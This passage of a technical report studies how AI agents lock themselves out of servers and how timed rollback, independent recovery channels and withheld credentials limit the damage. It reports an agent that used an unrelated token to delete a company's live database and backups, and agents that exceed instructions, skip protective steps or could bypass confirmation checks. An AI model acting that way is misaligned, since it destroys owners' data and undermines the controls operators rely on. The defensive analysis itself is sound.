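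Surveys of outages, which usually ask operators what caused each one, can show what share followed a configuration change. That share can rise even if changes become no riskier. If 40 of 100 outages came from configuration and 60 from hardware, halving the hardware failures would raise the configuration share from 40% to 57%. According to the abstract of *STRATUS*, software bugs and misconfigurations are reported to be more frequent than the hundreds of machine failures and thousands of disk failures in a large cluster. The comparison supports paying attention to configuration, but it combines two causes and includes no count of changes. Many configuration faults also leave operators' access intact.

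The tendency to publish striking cases also distorts comparisons between agents and people. A lockout caused by an AI agent makes a better story than one caused by a typing error, so published accounts may exaggerate the agents' share. But companies have an incentive to underreport lockouts caused by their own agent products, and there is no good way to tell from the reports alone which bias is larger.

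Even a complete list of incidents can contain wrong causes. Wang and colleagues searched the raw records of 58 failed runs and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of the 25. The finding came from a text search, so it does not depend on Claude's judgement. People investigating lockouts could make similar errors, such as blaming an agent for a hosting company's network fault.

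A hosting company and an agent's developer could produce a better count together. The hosting company can see when a customer's SSH logins start to fail and the customer opens the recovery console, while the developer can see how many firewall and login changes its agents make. Neither has both sets of records, and matching them would require customers' consent.

### A test that would measure the lockout rate

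A direct test would place the agent on one computer and give it SSH access to a disposable server. The researchers would keep a console that the agent could not use. As in *UndoBench*, each task would run in pairs, here on two versions of the server that look similar but differ in one setting:

| Task for the agent | Safer version | Hazardous version |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the firewall | sshd listens on port 22 | sshd listens on port 2222 |
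| Disable password logins | Operators have working keys | Operators have only passwords |
| Disable root login | An ordinary user can log in and use sudo | Only root can log in |
| Delete old firewall rules | The default policy accepts traffic | The default policy drops traffic |
| Install updates and reboot | Saved network settings are correct | Saved network settings contain an error not yet in force |

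Each hazardous version has a safe solution, which may be to stop and ask. The researchers should add tasks unrelated to access, such as changing the time zone, to measure how often agents alter login settings without being asked. Half the prompts should state exactly what the agent may change, because this made a large difference in the earlier tests of overreach.

When the agent reports that it has finished, a third computer would try to open a new connection, log in with the operators' usual account, run a command and obtain root rights. If the login fails, it would try again after any temporary ban has expired, so that a ban is not mistaken for a lasting lockout. After a successful login, the researchers would reboot the server and repeat the test to catch faults in the saved settings. They would also run the same checks on servers that no agent had touched, to measure how often the test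 itself fails.

A simple lockout count would treat a run as safe even if the agent gave up without attempting a change, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro with thinking did in 7.9% of runs in *NetConfArena*. Researchers should therefore also record whether the agent completed the task, and report the lockout rate separately for runs in which it changed an access setting.

Every combination would run with and without timed rollback, which reverses a change unless someone confirms it in time. The login test has to wait until the timer has expired. There are then three outcomes to count besides ordinary success:

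- rollback restored access after a lockout
- the lockout remained, for example because the agent had confirmed the change through its old session
- rollback reversed a good change because the agent forgot to confirm it.

In some runs the agent should be free to skip the rollback, since the results of Ma and colleagues suggest that some agents would.

The number of runs a test needs depends on how rare lockouts are. If 300 independent runs produce none, the true rate could still be about 1%, because (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a lockout. Testing whether rollback reduces lasting lockouts from 5% to 1% takes fewer, about 285 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated runs of one task tend to fail in the same way, so 30 task variants with ten runs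 each would be more informative than three variants with 100 runs each.

After a lockout, the researchers should leave the server as it is. The agent would get a fixed time to regain access by whatever means it still had, and then a person would repair the server through the console. If the researchers recorded how long the agent and the person each took, the test would measure recovery time as well as how often lockouts happen.

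The resulting rate would overestimate lockouts in ordinary use, because half the test servers would contain a deliberate hazard. An operator could correct for this by weighting the lockout rate for each setting by the share of its own servers that have that setting. Suppose that agents locked themselves out of 30% of test servers with SSH on port 2222 and 1% of the others. For the earlier example of a fleet where 12% of servers used port 2222, the expected rate would be 0.12 × 30% + 0.88 × 1%, or about 4.5%.

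## Rollback that runs unless someone confirms the change

With timed rollback, a machine restores its old settings after a set time unless someone confirms the new ones. An agent that has locked itself out cannot confirm, so the old settings return and it regains access without doing anything. An ordinary rollback needs someone who can still reach the machine.

### The steps

Suppose that an agent wants to change a server's firewall or SSH settings. With timed rollback, the procedure is as follows:

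1. The agent saves a copy of every setting that the change may affect on the server's own disk.
2. It starts a timer on the server that will restore the copy, and checks that the timer is running.
3. It applies the change.
4. It opens a new connection from another computer, logs in with the account that operators normally use, and obtains root rights.
5. If the login works, the agent confirms the change, which stops the timer.
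6. If the timer runs out first, the server puts the saved copy back and makes the affected programs load it.

The timer has to run on the server because a restore command from elsewhere might not get through after step 3. For the same reason, the agent has to start it before making the change.

A confirmation can fail to arrive even when the change hasn't locked the agent out, because the agent crashed, lost its own internet connection or took too long. The server then undoes a change that worked. This usually does little harm, because the agent can still log in and make the change again.

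### Confirming over a new connection

In the earlier firewall example, the agent's open session survived a change that blocked every new login. If the agent confirmed such a change through that session, it would stop the timer and the lockout would remain.

The safest arrangement is to send the confirmation over a new connection. A change that blocks new logins then also blocks the confirmation, so the rollback runs even if the agent did not test a new login.

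If the new login fails, the agent can use the old session to restore the saved copy immediately instead of waiting for the timer.

### Confirmed commits on routers and switches

NETCONF is a standard protocol that software uses to configure routers, switches and similar equipment. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011) defines a timed rollback for it called "confirmed commit", a confusing name because the change still needs confirmation. A note in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* links this usage to Junos, the operating system of Juniper Networks' equipment.

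A NETCONF client can prepare its changes in a candidate configuration, a draft that does not affect the running device. A commit applies the whole draft, or none of it if any part fails. After a confirmed commit, the device restores the earlier configuration unless the client sends an ordinary commit within 600 seconds. The client can set a different time limit, restart the timer with another confirmed commit, or cancel the change immediately.

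An option called `persist` determines what happens if the session drops. Without it, the device has to restore the old configuration when the session ends for any reason. This can make a lockout very short, although the device may take a while to detect that a silent connection is dead. The client also has to confirm from the session that made the change, so it has to test new logins over a second connection and then return to the first to confirm.

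With `persist`, the client chooses a token, and any session that presents it can confirm the change, so the agent can confirm over a new connection. The disadvantage is that a dropped session no longer triggers a rollback. Only the timer or an explicit cancellation can undo the change, as Kent explained in *Re: RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, a message to the standard's mailing list. The option suits changes that are meant to interrupt the session, such as giving the device a new address.

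Junos has a command for the same purpose, `commit confirmed`. According to Juniper Networks' *Commit the Configuration*, the device returns to its previous configuration after 10 minutes unless the operator confirms the change, and the operator can set a different number of minutes. The training site Rayka demonstrates the command on a virtual router by deleting the SSH service with a one-minute limit. In this single test of a self-inflicted lockout, the connection breaks and access returns after a minute.

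Operators can also make timed rollback a standard part of changing equipment. Juniper Networks' *Confirmed-commit from Junos Space Network Management Platform* describes management software that uses confirmed commits by default on every device that supports them.

The default waiting time varies, even within one product. For OcNOS, another operating system for network equipment, IP Infusion's *Commit Rollback* gives a default of 300 seconds, while its *Transactions* gives 600 seconds for NETCONF. An agent should therefore set the time explicitly.

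### Timed rollback on Linux

Ubuntu's network configuration tool, Netplan, has a `netplan try` command that applies a configuration and reverts it after 120 seconds unless the user accepts it at a prompt. The feature request, Launchpad's *'netplan try' feature in netplan 0.35*, explains that the prompt checks that the user still has access, and that 120 seconds gives the network time to settle.

The user can also accept or reject the configuration by sending the program a signal, a short message from one process to another. An agent could start `netplan try` in one session, log in again, and send the accepting signal from the new session. Netplan's manual page does not specify what happens if the original session drops, so operators should test this on their own version before relying on it. The page also warns users to check whether the old configuration has returned, because of known bugs.

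`netplan try` covers network settings but not sshd. For other files, an administrator can schedule a restore job with `at`, a standard program that runs a command once at a chosen time. On Ubuntu, root could protect a change to the SSH configuration like this:

```
cp -p /etc/ssh/sshd_config /root/sshd_config.before
echo 'cp -p /root/sshd_config.before /etc/ssh/sshd_config
systemctl restart ssh' | at now + 5 minutes
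```

The command `atq` lists the waiting job, and the administrator confirms the change by running `atrm` with the job's number, which deletes the job. Otherwise, the job runs even if the session that created it drops. It restores only the files that the administrator included.

Deploy-rs automates the whole procedure for NixOS, a Linux distribution that builds each system from a written description and keeps earlier versions. Serokell's *Our New Nix Deployment Tool* describes how the server creates a "canary" file after activating a new version. If the computer that sent the update does not delete this file within 30 seconds, the server returns to the previous version. According to the project's guide, Serokell's *deploy-rs*, the tool makes this check by connecting to the server after activation, and the feature is on by default.

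A mistake can last longer than the "only 30 seconds at most" that Serokell claims, because its code starts the countdown only after the activation script has finished. If the script cuts off the network early and then runs for another minute, the outage includes that minute, the 30 seconds and the time needed to reactivate the old version. If the script never finishes, the countdown never starts. The code does handle a dropped session, because the program on the server ignores the signal that would normally stop the program.

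| Method | Default wait | How to confirm | If the session drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| NETCONF without `persist` | 600 seconds | Commit from the same session | Device restores the old settings |
| NETCONF with `persist` | 600 seconds | Commit with the token, from any session | Timer continues |
| Junos `commit confirmed` | 10 minutes | `commit` or `commit check` | Timer continues |
| `netplan try` | 120 seconds | Prompt or signal | Not specified in the manual |
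| Job scheduled with `at` | None; the user sets it | Delete the job | Job still runs |
| deploy-rs | 30 seconds after activation | Delete the canary file | Timer continues |

### Choosing the timer

The timer has to cover everything between starting it and confirming the change. For a language-model agent, this includes the time the model takes to read each result and choose the next command. The figures below are invented for an agent that changes SSH and firewall settings on one server:

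| Step | Typical case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the new settings | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Restart sshd and load the firewall rules | 3 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Read results and choose the next command, three times | 30 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Log in from outside and obtain root rights | 5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Confirm | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| Total | 41 seconds | 185 seconds |

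A 300-second timer covers the slow case with 115 seconds to spare. Netplan's default of 120 seconds would be long enough in the typical case but would undo a good change in the slow one.

The 30-second default in deploy-rs is practical because the countdown starts after activation and no language model is involved. With the same figures, logging in and confirming typically takes 6 seconds, but it takes 45 seconds in the slow case, so a poor connection could still cause an unnecessary rollback. One user in the forum thread *Dead man switch for nixos-rebuild switch / boot* calls the tool's automatic rollback "sometimes iffy" and suggests that the internet connection may be the reason.

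An agent can shorten the procedure by writing the login test and the confirmation as one script before it starts the timer. The script then needs no input from the model while the timer is running, and the totals fall to 11 and 65 seconds. If a person has to approve the result, the timer must also cover their response time.

If the change in the example locks the agent out, the server restores the old settings after 300 seconds, so the outage lasts about five minutes. In the server audit case, the owner needed two hours. The five-minute figure assumes that the saved copy includes everything the agent changed.

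According to rentierdigital.xyz, that owner used an automation program that was still running to write a repair script to the server's disk, but the program lacked the root rights needed to run it. If root had scheduled a restore job before the change, he would not have needed another way in.

A longer timer prolongs real lockouts but causes fewer unnecessary rollbacks. Suppose 1% of changes cause a lockout. Extending the timer from 5 to 10 minutes adds 300 seconds to each lockout, or an average of 3 seconds per change. If redoing the work after an unnecessary rollback takes 180 seconds, the longer timer saves time overall when it prevents such rollbacks in more than about 1.7% of changes (3 ÷ 180). This calculation treats all lost time as equally harmful. On a server where a firewall mistake also cuts off customers, a shorter timer with a prepared test script is the better choice.

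### Restoring a last-known-good copy

A saved copy of a working configuration is useful only if something loads it. Junos can keep 49 earlier configurations, but someone has to log in to select one. On a mailing list for network engineers, DeLong (2022, *junos config commit question*) suggested undoing a bad Junos change by loading the previous version and committing again. Another engineer, Jay Hennigan, pointed out that a remote operator cannot do this if the bad change has cut off access. DeLong replied that the operator should have used a confirmed commit in that case.

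A console does not always solve this. In the forum thread *Nixops*, a NixOS user describes a DigitalOcean server whose recovery console started too late to show the boot menu, where the user had hoped to choose an earlier version of the system. The user proposed a countdown that only a health check from another machine could stop, which is essentially what deploy-rs does.

Some software loads a known good copy when it detects an invalid one. This works without a confirmation, but only for faults that the software can recognise. OpenClaw has several protections of this kind. OpenClaw's *Config validation and probes*, in its September 2026 version, distinguishes three situations:

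- If someone edits the configuration file while the gateway is running and the result is invalid, the gateway ignores the edit and continues with its current settings.
- If OpenClaw's own commands try to save an invalid configuration, they reject it and keep a copy for inspection.
- If the gateway finds an invalid configuration at startup, it may be able to convert outdated settings automatically. Otherwise it leaves the file unchanged and does not start.

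In the last situation, a person may have to run `openclaw doctor --fix`, which can restore the last-known-good copy. If someone starts the gateway from a terminal, it can offer to run that command and try once more. If no user is present, it only prints the command, which an owner who normally reaches the agent through Telegram would not see.

With these protections, the running gateway in the WhatsApp case described earlier would have ignored the agent's invalid edit, but it would still have loaded the file and failed when it restarted. The agent could have avoided this by running `openclaw config validate` first.

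Whether a configuration counts as "last known good" also depends on the test it passed. OpenClaw compares new configurations with the last good one and rejects some that have lost required fields or become much smaller. But a valid configuration can still contain the wrong chat account. With timed rollback, the owner would have to reply through the new account before the change became permanent.

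### Reboots during and after the countdown

If the rollback timer exists only in a running program, a reboot ends it. The countdown in deploy-rs has this weakness. The server selects the new version before the countdown begins, so after a reboot it will probably start that version with no timer running. A job scheduled with `at` is safer because `at` keeps its jobs on disk and should run an overdue one after the machine restarts.

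Under the original NETCONF standard, a device that reboots before the confirmation has to restore the old configuration. A correction that the RFC Editor lists as verified in 2019 allows the device to keep waiting for the confirmation if the commit used `persist`. This matters for equipment that always restarts when its configuration changes, like that described in another mailing-list message, *Re: RFC6241 (3821)*. Without `persist`, each restart would end the session and undo the change.

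Another remedy is to save the new settings only after the test has succeeded. Some NETCONF devices keep separate running and startup configurations. The client changes the running configuration, tests it, confirms it and only then copies it to the startup configuration. If the device reboots before the copy, it loads the old settings.

Some faults appear only at the next reboot, so a login test beforehand cannot find them. The switch in *Dead man switch for nixos-rebuild switch / boot* also covers changes that take effect at the next startup, whereas deploy-rs skips its confirmation for them. But no timer inside the operating system can help if the system does not start, as with Shlegeris's desktop. An administrator can tell GRUB to use a new kernel for one startup only, so that the old one returns when someone or something outside the system switches the machine off and on again.

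### Settings outside the saved copy

In the server audit case, restoring the SSH configuration file would have removed the four settings the agent added and let sshd start, but it would not have restored root's `authorized_keys` file or another account's shell, because Linux stores both elsewhere. An agent should list the files and settings it intends to change before it saves anything, and a restore job should cover the whole list.

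Restoring a configuration file does not necessarily recreate settings that existed only in memory, such as the routing rules that Datadog's machines lost. A restore job for such rules has to record them before the change and add them back, or restart the machine if its normal startup recreates them. Even `netplan try`, a tool built for this purpose, cannot back out a few settings, according to Launchpad's description.

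Changes to a cloud provider's firewall are harder to roll back automatically because the provider stores the rules in its own systems. A job on the server can change them only with credentials for the provider's management interface, and storing those credentials on every server would create a security risk. It is safer to run the timer on a separate machine that already manages the provider's settings and does not depend on that firewall.

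A successful rollback can also look like a failure. If the agent keeps trying to log in during the countdown, fail2ban or sshd may block its address, and the block can outlast the timer. The agent should make one or two attempts, wait for the timer to expire, then try again. Once it is back in, it needs to know that the rollback ran, or it may repeat the same change. Junos sends a message to everyone logged in when it rolls back, but a locked-out agent will miss that and should check the commit history instead.

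Restoring a complete file can erase other people's work, as Waghmare and Sufi found in their experiments. Enns gives the same warning about confirmed commits and strongly recommends locking the configuration before editing it, so that nobody else can change it during the countdown.

The timer can also fail. The documentation of NixFleet, software for managing many NixOS machines, describes a bug that kept unconfirmed changes from being marked as expired after their deadline. The program compared the deadline with the current time as text, but the deadline had the letter T between the date and the hour, while the current time had a space. T sorts after a space, so a deadline that had passed earlier the same day still appeared to be in the future. Operators can find such bugs by making a harmless change, leaving it unconfirmed and checking whether the old setting returns.

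### Agents that confirm without testing

Timed rollback does not help if the agent confirms every change automatically. It may run the confirmation as the last line of a script, or confirm through its old session even after the login test fails. In tests by Ma and colleagues, agents often skipped a protective step, which suggests that a written instruction may not be enough to prevent this.

Junos makes it easier to confirm a change by accident. Normally, `commit check` checks the draft configuration for errors without activating it, but according to Juniper Networks, running it after `commit confirmed` also keeps the new configuration. An agent that runs it out of habit to check for errors could make an untested change permanent.

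The remedy is to let a separate program test and confirm the change. In deploy-rs, the program on the sending computer connects to the server and deletes the canary file, so a language model that starts the deployment does not have to decide whether the test passed. With NETCONF, a separate program could make the confirmed commit without giving the agent the `persist` token. An agent with root rights on the server could still bypass either arrangement, for example by deleting the canary file directly. Protection is stronger if the agent lacks root rights and can change settings only through the separate program.

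An automatic test can also reject a change that works as intended. If an agent moves SSH from port 22 to port 2222, deploy-rs may still try the old port, fail to connect and roll back. Serokell's guide says users have to turn the feature off for such changes, which removes the protection during a change that could lock them out. Making the change in two stages avoids this. The agent first makes sshd listen on both ports and opens both in the firewall. After a successful login on port 2222, it updates the deployment tool and closes port 22 in a second change, again with a timer.

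### Changes to several machines

Timed rollback is especially useful for a fleet because each machine has its own timer. In the earlier example of 500 servers with a shared fault, repairing each one through a console took 250 hours in total. With a five-minute timer on each server, all 500 would be unreachable for those five minutes, then recover at about the same time without manual work.

Changes that have to match on several machines are harder. Suppose two routers encrypt the link between them and an agent gives both a new key. If one keeps the new key and the other returns to the old one, the link fails even though each router has a valid configuration. The agent should therefore confirm neither change until both routers have passed their tests.

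deploy-rs can treat several deployments as one. When a user lists multiple targets and one deployment fails, the tool stops and rolls back those that had already succeeded, unless the user has turned this off. To do this, it has to reach the machines again after they have passed their own tests. Junos offers a two-step commit, in which operators first prepare the configuration on each device and then activate all of them together. This shortens the period in which the devices disagree, but it does not coordinate what happens if one of them later rolls back.

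The agent can still lose its connection after confirming the change on one router but before confirming it on the other. The second router then returns to its old key, leaving them with different keys. Sending the confirmations close together makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. Where the equipment allows it, the agent can first make both routers accept either key, then switch them to the new key, and finally remove the old one. Each stage works even if only one router has completed it.

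### Rollbacks that reopen a security hole

Rollback can restore a configuration that was reachable but unsafe. If an agent removes a stolen key from `authorized_keys` and the confirmation fails, the server restores the key. A failed confirmation would also undo a firewall rule that closes an exposed database, or a security patch. An attacker who knows about the timer could try to bring back the old settings by blocking the confirmation, for example by flooding the server with connections.

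One solution is to restore a configuration chosen by the operator instead of the previous one. *Confirmed commit with user specified automatic rollback configuration* (Subbaiah, 2024), a patent assigned to Juniper Networks, describes a device that does this when the timer runs out, but it does not show that any product includes the design. On Linux, an administrator can get the same effect with a restore job that opens SSH only to a management address and leaves everything else closed.

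An agent can also separate the urgent change from the risky one. It first checks, over a new connection, that the operators' own key works, then deletes the stolen key without a timer. It makes any wider changes to the SSH settings afterward, with a timer and a saved copy that no longer contains the stolen key. If the vulnerability is serious and the operators have a working console, they may prefer losing network access to the server over leaving it open to an attacker.

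## Recovery channels that do not depend on the changed system

Timed rollback does not help if the server no longer starts, or if nobody set a timer before the change. Someone then has to reach the machine by a route that the change left working. Operators have several such routes, and each survives different faults.

### The channels and the faults they survive

A provider's console gives the customer the server's screen and keyboard in a web browser, or a connection to its serial port, which carries plain text. AWS's *EC2 Serial Console for instances* compares the serial version to a keyboard and monitor attached directly to the machine. The session stays open while the server reboots. According to AWS's *Configure access to the EC2 Serial Console*, the connection does not cross the customer's cloud network, so the firewall rules there do not affect it. In one demonstration, AWS used the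 console to log in to a server and fix a broken network setting, which restored SSH access.

A management controller is a small separate computer on a physical server's main board. According to CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, it works independently of the operating system, even when the server is shut down. An operator can use it to switch the power off and on, send keyboard input remotely, or start the server from a disk image. Management software usually communicates with it through IPMI, an older protocol, or Redfish, a newer one that uses web technology. Moore (2026) explains in *Lights Out* that some controllers have their own network port and others share the server's. With a shared port, one bad cable or switch setting cuts off both the server and its controller.

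A rescue boot starts the server from a different operating system, either one supplied by the hosting company or a disk image that the controller presents as a drive. The operator can then mount the server's own disk and correct the firewall rules or add a key without logging in to the broken system.

Cloud customers can get a similar result by attaching the disk to another machine. AWS's *How do I access the EC2 Serial Console* gives the steps for a Linux server. The operator stops the server, detaches its disk, attaches the disk to a temporary rescue machine in the same zone, makes the repair there and moves the disk back. Stopping the server erases any temporary storage and changes the server's public address unless the customer has reserved one. AWS may also delete a stopped server if it belongs to a group that AWS resizes automatically, so the operator should remove the server from the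 group before stopping it.

Some providers also offer a program that runs on the server and executes commands it fetches from the provider. Providers often call it an agent, although it does not choose the commands. Because the program makes an outgoing connection, it can be used to repair sshd or a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic, but not a server that has lost its routes or failed to start.

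The usefulness of a separate management network depends on what it connects to. If it connects to sshd, operators can't log in through it when sshd stops. If it connects to a controller or a serial port, they can repair the server even when the main network is down, provided that the management network has its own connection to the outside.

Physical access survives the most faults but is usually the slowest, because someone has to travel to the machine, enter the building and know how to log in.

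| Channel | Firewall | sshd | Lost keys | Routing | Failed boot | Lost provider account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's console | Works | Works | Works with a password | Works | Works if prepared | Fails |
| Management controller | Works | Works | Works | Works for faults on the server | Works | Works on owned hardware |
| Rescue boot | Works | Works | Works | Works for faults on the server | Works | Works on owned hardware |
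| Disk attached to another machine | Works | Works | Works | Works for faults on the server | Works | Fails |
| Provider's command program | Works if outgoing traffic passes | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Management network leading to a controller | Works | Works | Works | Works for faults on the server or main network | Works | Works on owned hardware |
| Physical access | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works on owned hardware |

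The table assumes that the operator has whatever passwords the channel requires. If the disk is encrypted, the operator also needs the decryption key to repair it from a rescue system. The operator can use a console to repair a failed boot only if the console shows the boot menu, which AWS customers must set up on every server beforehand.

### A test of independence

An operator can check a channel before an emergency by listing everything it needs under five headings: network, DNS, identity service (the system that checks who is logging in), credentials and power. If the planned change could break anything on the list, the operator should not count on that channel.

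In the notation used earlier, let D(c) be the set of things that channel c needs, and B(x) the set of things that a change to setting x could break. The channel passes if the two sets have nothing in common:

D(c) ∩ B(x) = ∅

A channel that passes the test will still be in C(s′), the set of channels that work after the change, unless something unrelated fails. A channel that does not pass may still work, because the test deliberately rules out any channel the change could break, even though such changes often break nothing.

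B(x) should include everything the agent could alter with its permissions, not only what its task mentions, because agents sometimes exceed their instructions.

The same lists show how much two recovery channels depend on each other. Suppose two channels each fail 10% of the time when needed. If they fail independently, both fail 1% of the time. If half of each channel's failures come from one shared login service, both fail about 5.3% of the time, so the second channel adds much less protection than it seems to.

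### One rented server

Suppose a company rents a server from AWS and asks an agent to change the server's firewall and SSH settings. The next table applies the test three times, each time assuming that the agent could break more.

| Channel | Agent could break only firewall and SSH settings | Agent could break anything on the server | Agent could break anything in the AWS account |
|---|---|---|---|
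| New SSH login | Struck out | Struck out | Struck out |
| Provider's command program | Remains if outgoing traffic passes | Struck out | Struck out |
| Serial console | Remains | Struck out | Struck out |
| Disk attached to another machine | Remains | Remains if the data is intact | Struck out |
| Copy of the disk in the same account | Remains | Remains | Struck out |
| Copy of the data with another company | Remains | Remains | Remains |

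The middle column applies to any agent with root rights. Such an agent could change the console password, lock the account that uses it or damage the boot settings. The last column applies if the agent also has, or can find, credentials for the whole AWS account. The copy stored with the other company remains only if the agent has no credentials for that company.

A recovery channel can depend on the locked server in ways that are easy to miss. If the company runs its password manager on that server, the lockout also blocks access to the console password. If the server handles the company's email, the login code for the AWS account may never arrive. The company can avoid both problems by keeping an offline copy of the password and using a login method that doesn't rely on its own email.

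### One large network

An operator with its own routers has more needs to list, and many of them depend on the network it is trying to repair:

| Need | Dependency to strike out | Independent alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Management traffic crosses the core routers | Separate equipment and an uplink from another company |
| DNS | Engineers look up router names on the company's own servers | Saved list of numerical addresses |
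| Identity service | Routers check logins with a central server | Local emergency account on each router |
| Credentials | Password store runs in a company data centre | Offline copy |
| Power | Management equipment shares the routers' supply | Separate supply or battery |

Rogers would have failed the test in the first row because its management network ran through its core network. A line from a second company also fails if it uses the operator's own cables, so the operator should ask where the line runs.

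A provider account can also be a shared dependency. Railway hosts its customers' applications on its own machines and on others rented from Google Cloud and AWS. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes how the suspension eventually cut off access even to applications that did not run on Google's machines.

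Railway had connected the three groups of machines with redundant fibre links and spread its control software over several Google zones. It had also tested the loss of individual machines and components. But the servers that directed customers' traffic got their list of routes from control software that ran only on Google Cloud. These servers kept working from saved copies until the copies expired. Applications on Railway's own machines and on AWS then became unreachable, although they were still running.

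Railway's dashboard, API and customer login had failed at once, so customers could not use them to move or repair anything. They also could not retrieve their database backups, according to InfoQ (2026). If Railway had checked what would fail without its Google account, it would have found that the routes, the login and the backups would all be lost together. Checking one machine or zone at a time would not have revealed this.

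Google restored access to the account ten minutes after Railway identified the suspension, but the disks, machines and network each needed separate recovery. Traffic began to flow again more than three hours later, and the outage lasted about eight hours. Railway has since said it will remove the dependency and use Google Cloud only as a backup.

Losing a provider account is probably rare, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) covers an earlier outage of this kind at UniSuper, a pension fund with 615,000 members.

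### PocketOS and the backups its agent could delete

Less than four weeks before the Google suspension, an agent deleted the database and backups of another Railway customer, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Although this was a data deletion rather than a lockout, it shows that an agent can also destroy the means of recovery.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the customer's side. Crane, the founder, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026, the agent hit a credentials problem while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a virtual disk. It searched for a token, a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses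 and did not know it could also delete volumes.

The agent then sent Railway a single command that deleted the live database in nine seconds. Wiping the volume also deleted its backups, as Railway's documentation said it would. The most recent other backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane restarted the service from it and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

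Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday, 26 April, that the data had been recovered. Crane said Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also gave 30 minutes, counted from when he and Crane connected, so neither figure is measured from the deletion itself. Crane said he had publicly tagged Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion and received a reply.

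Two days later, Railway described its backups in a blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes there that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Both parties agree that the data was recovered, but their statements do not make clear which copy Railway used.

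Crane could not have known that recovery was possible. Another Railway customer's volume had disappeared on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told that customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Only deletions made through the dashboard could be undone within 48 hours. It is unclear whether the disaster backups could have saved that customer's data too.

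The volume backups would have failed the independence test, because the token could delete the volume that held them. The disaster backups survived because neither the agent nor PocketOS controlled them, but this also meant that PocketOS could not restore them itself and had to wait for Railway. A copy stored with another company, under credentials that the agent could not find, would have been just as safe from the agent and available immediately.

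Railway now also delays deletions through the API by 48 hours, and it delays deletion of the backups. This gives customers time to notice a mistake, unless the agent has access to a token that can shorten the delay.

### Every extra channel is another way in

The main objection to recovery channels is that attackers can use them too. A management controller runs independently of the server's operating system, so security software on the server may not detect an intruder who uses it. Reinstalling the operating system may not remove the intruder either, because the controller stores its software and accounts in its own memory.

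Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that a survey by the company Lava found 36,872 controllers answering on the public internet. Of these, 24,650 gave anyone who asked a value calculated from an account's password. An attacker can test guesses against this value on their own computer, so the controller records no failed logins. The researchers judged that about a third of the passwords behind the captured values could be recovered using public password lists or predictable factory formats. Moore's separate scan found 24,129 controllers with the same flaw, so the count is probably about right. The count covers only controllers exposed to the internet, so it does not show what share of all controllers is vulnerable.

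The flaw is part of the IPMI 2.0 standard, so an update cannot simply remove it. Other weaknesses come from the controller's own software. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in one widely used package. The company's security researchers also used the controller's remote keyboard and screen to change how the server started, and gained access to its operating system without a password. An administrator who has lost a password might do the same, so removing the feature would also remove a means of recovery.

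Attackers have used such weaknesses. In June 2025, CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC controller software to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack (CISA, 2025). *A Historic First*, published by Eclypsium, the company that disclosed the flaw, calls it the first controller vulnerability in the catalogue.

Help Net Security and NVIDIA recommend much the same protections:

- keep controllers off the public internet and on an isolated management network, which staff enter through a VPN or a guarded gateway machine
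- replace factory passwords during installation
- switch off anonymous accounts and outdated login modes
- install updates for the controller's software
- log and review logins and configuration changes.

CISA warned in 2023 that operators often overlook credentials, updates and network separation. Isolated devices still need secure credentials and updates. In Moore's scans, 0.55% of the devices on the public internet and 1.21% of those in company inventories completed a session without a password. Part of the difference arises because about a fifth of the public devices were decoys, which he did not test.

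These protections can also make recovery harder. If staff reach the controllers through a VPN that runs on the main network and checks passwords with the company's login service, a bad change that breaks either one could also block access to the controllers. The VPN should therefore have its own uplink and at least one local emergency account.

The objection is decisive against a controller that anyone on the internet can reach, since attackers may find it long before its owner needs it. It is weaker against an isolated controller or a cloud console that few people are allowed to use. AWS leaves its serial console off by default, and customers can restrict it to particular users and servers. If the operator can rebuild a server from a script in ten minutes, having no second channel may be the safest choice.

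### Whether the agent should hold the recovery credentials

An agent with access to a recovery channel could repair its own lockout at night, when no staff are available. It would save the most time across a fleet, because it could work on many servers at once. In the earlier example, people needed 250 hours to repair 500 servers by console. In the server audit case, the agent helped its owner use the console.

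The case against letting the agent use a recovery channel is that the channel then no longer protects the operator from the agent. An agent that has just misjudged one change may also misjudge the repair. Abdelwahab argues that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to continue and sometimes make things worse. He gives no measurements, and Railway had an interest in emphasising the agent's part in the incident. But a locked-out agent with credentials for a whole cloud account might do something drastic, such as replacing the server and losing the data on its local disk.

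Withholding the credentials takes more than leaving them out of the agent's instructions. At PocketOS, the token was in a file that the agent could read, although nobody had given it to the agent. Moore explains that software with root rights on a physical server can often add accounts or set passwords on the controller without logging in to it. Deployment tools can have similar gaps. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a tool that installs systems on physical machines. The flaw let users with permission to deploy a machine send commands to its controller.

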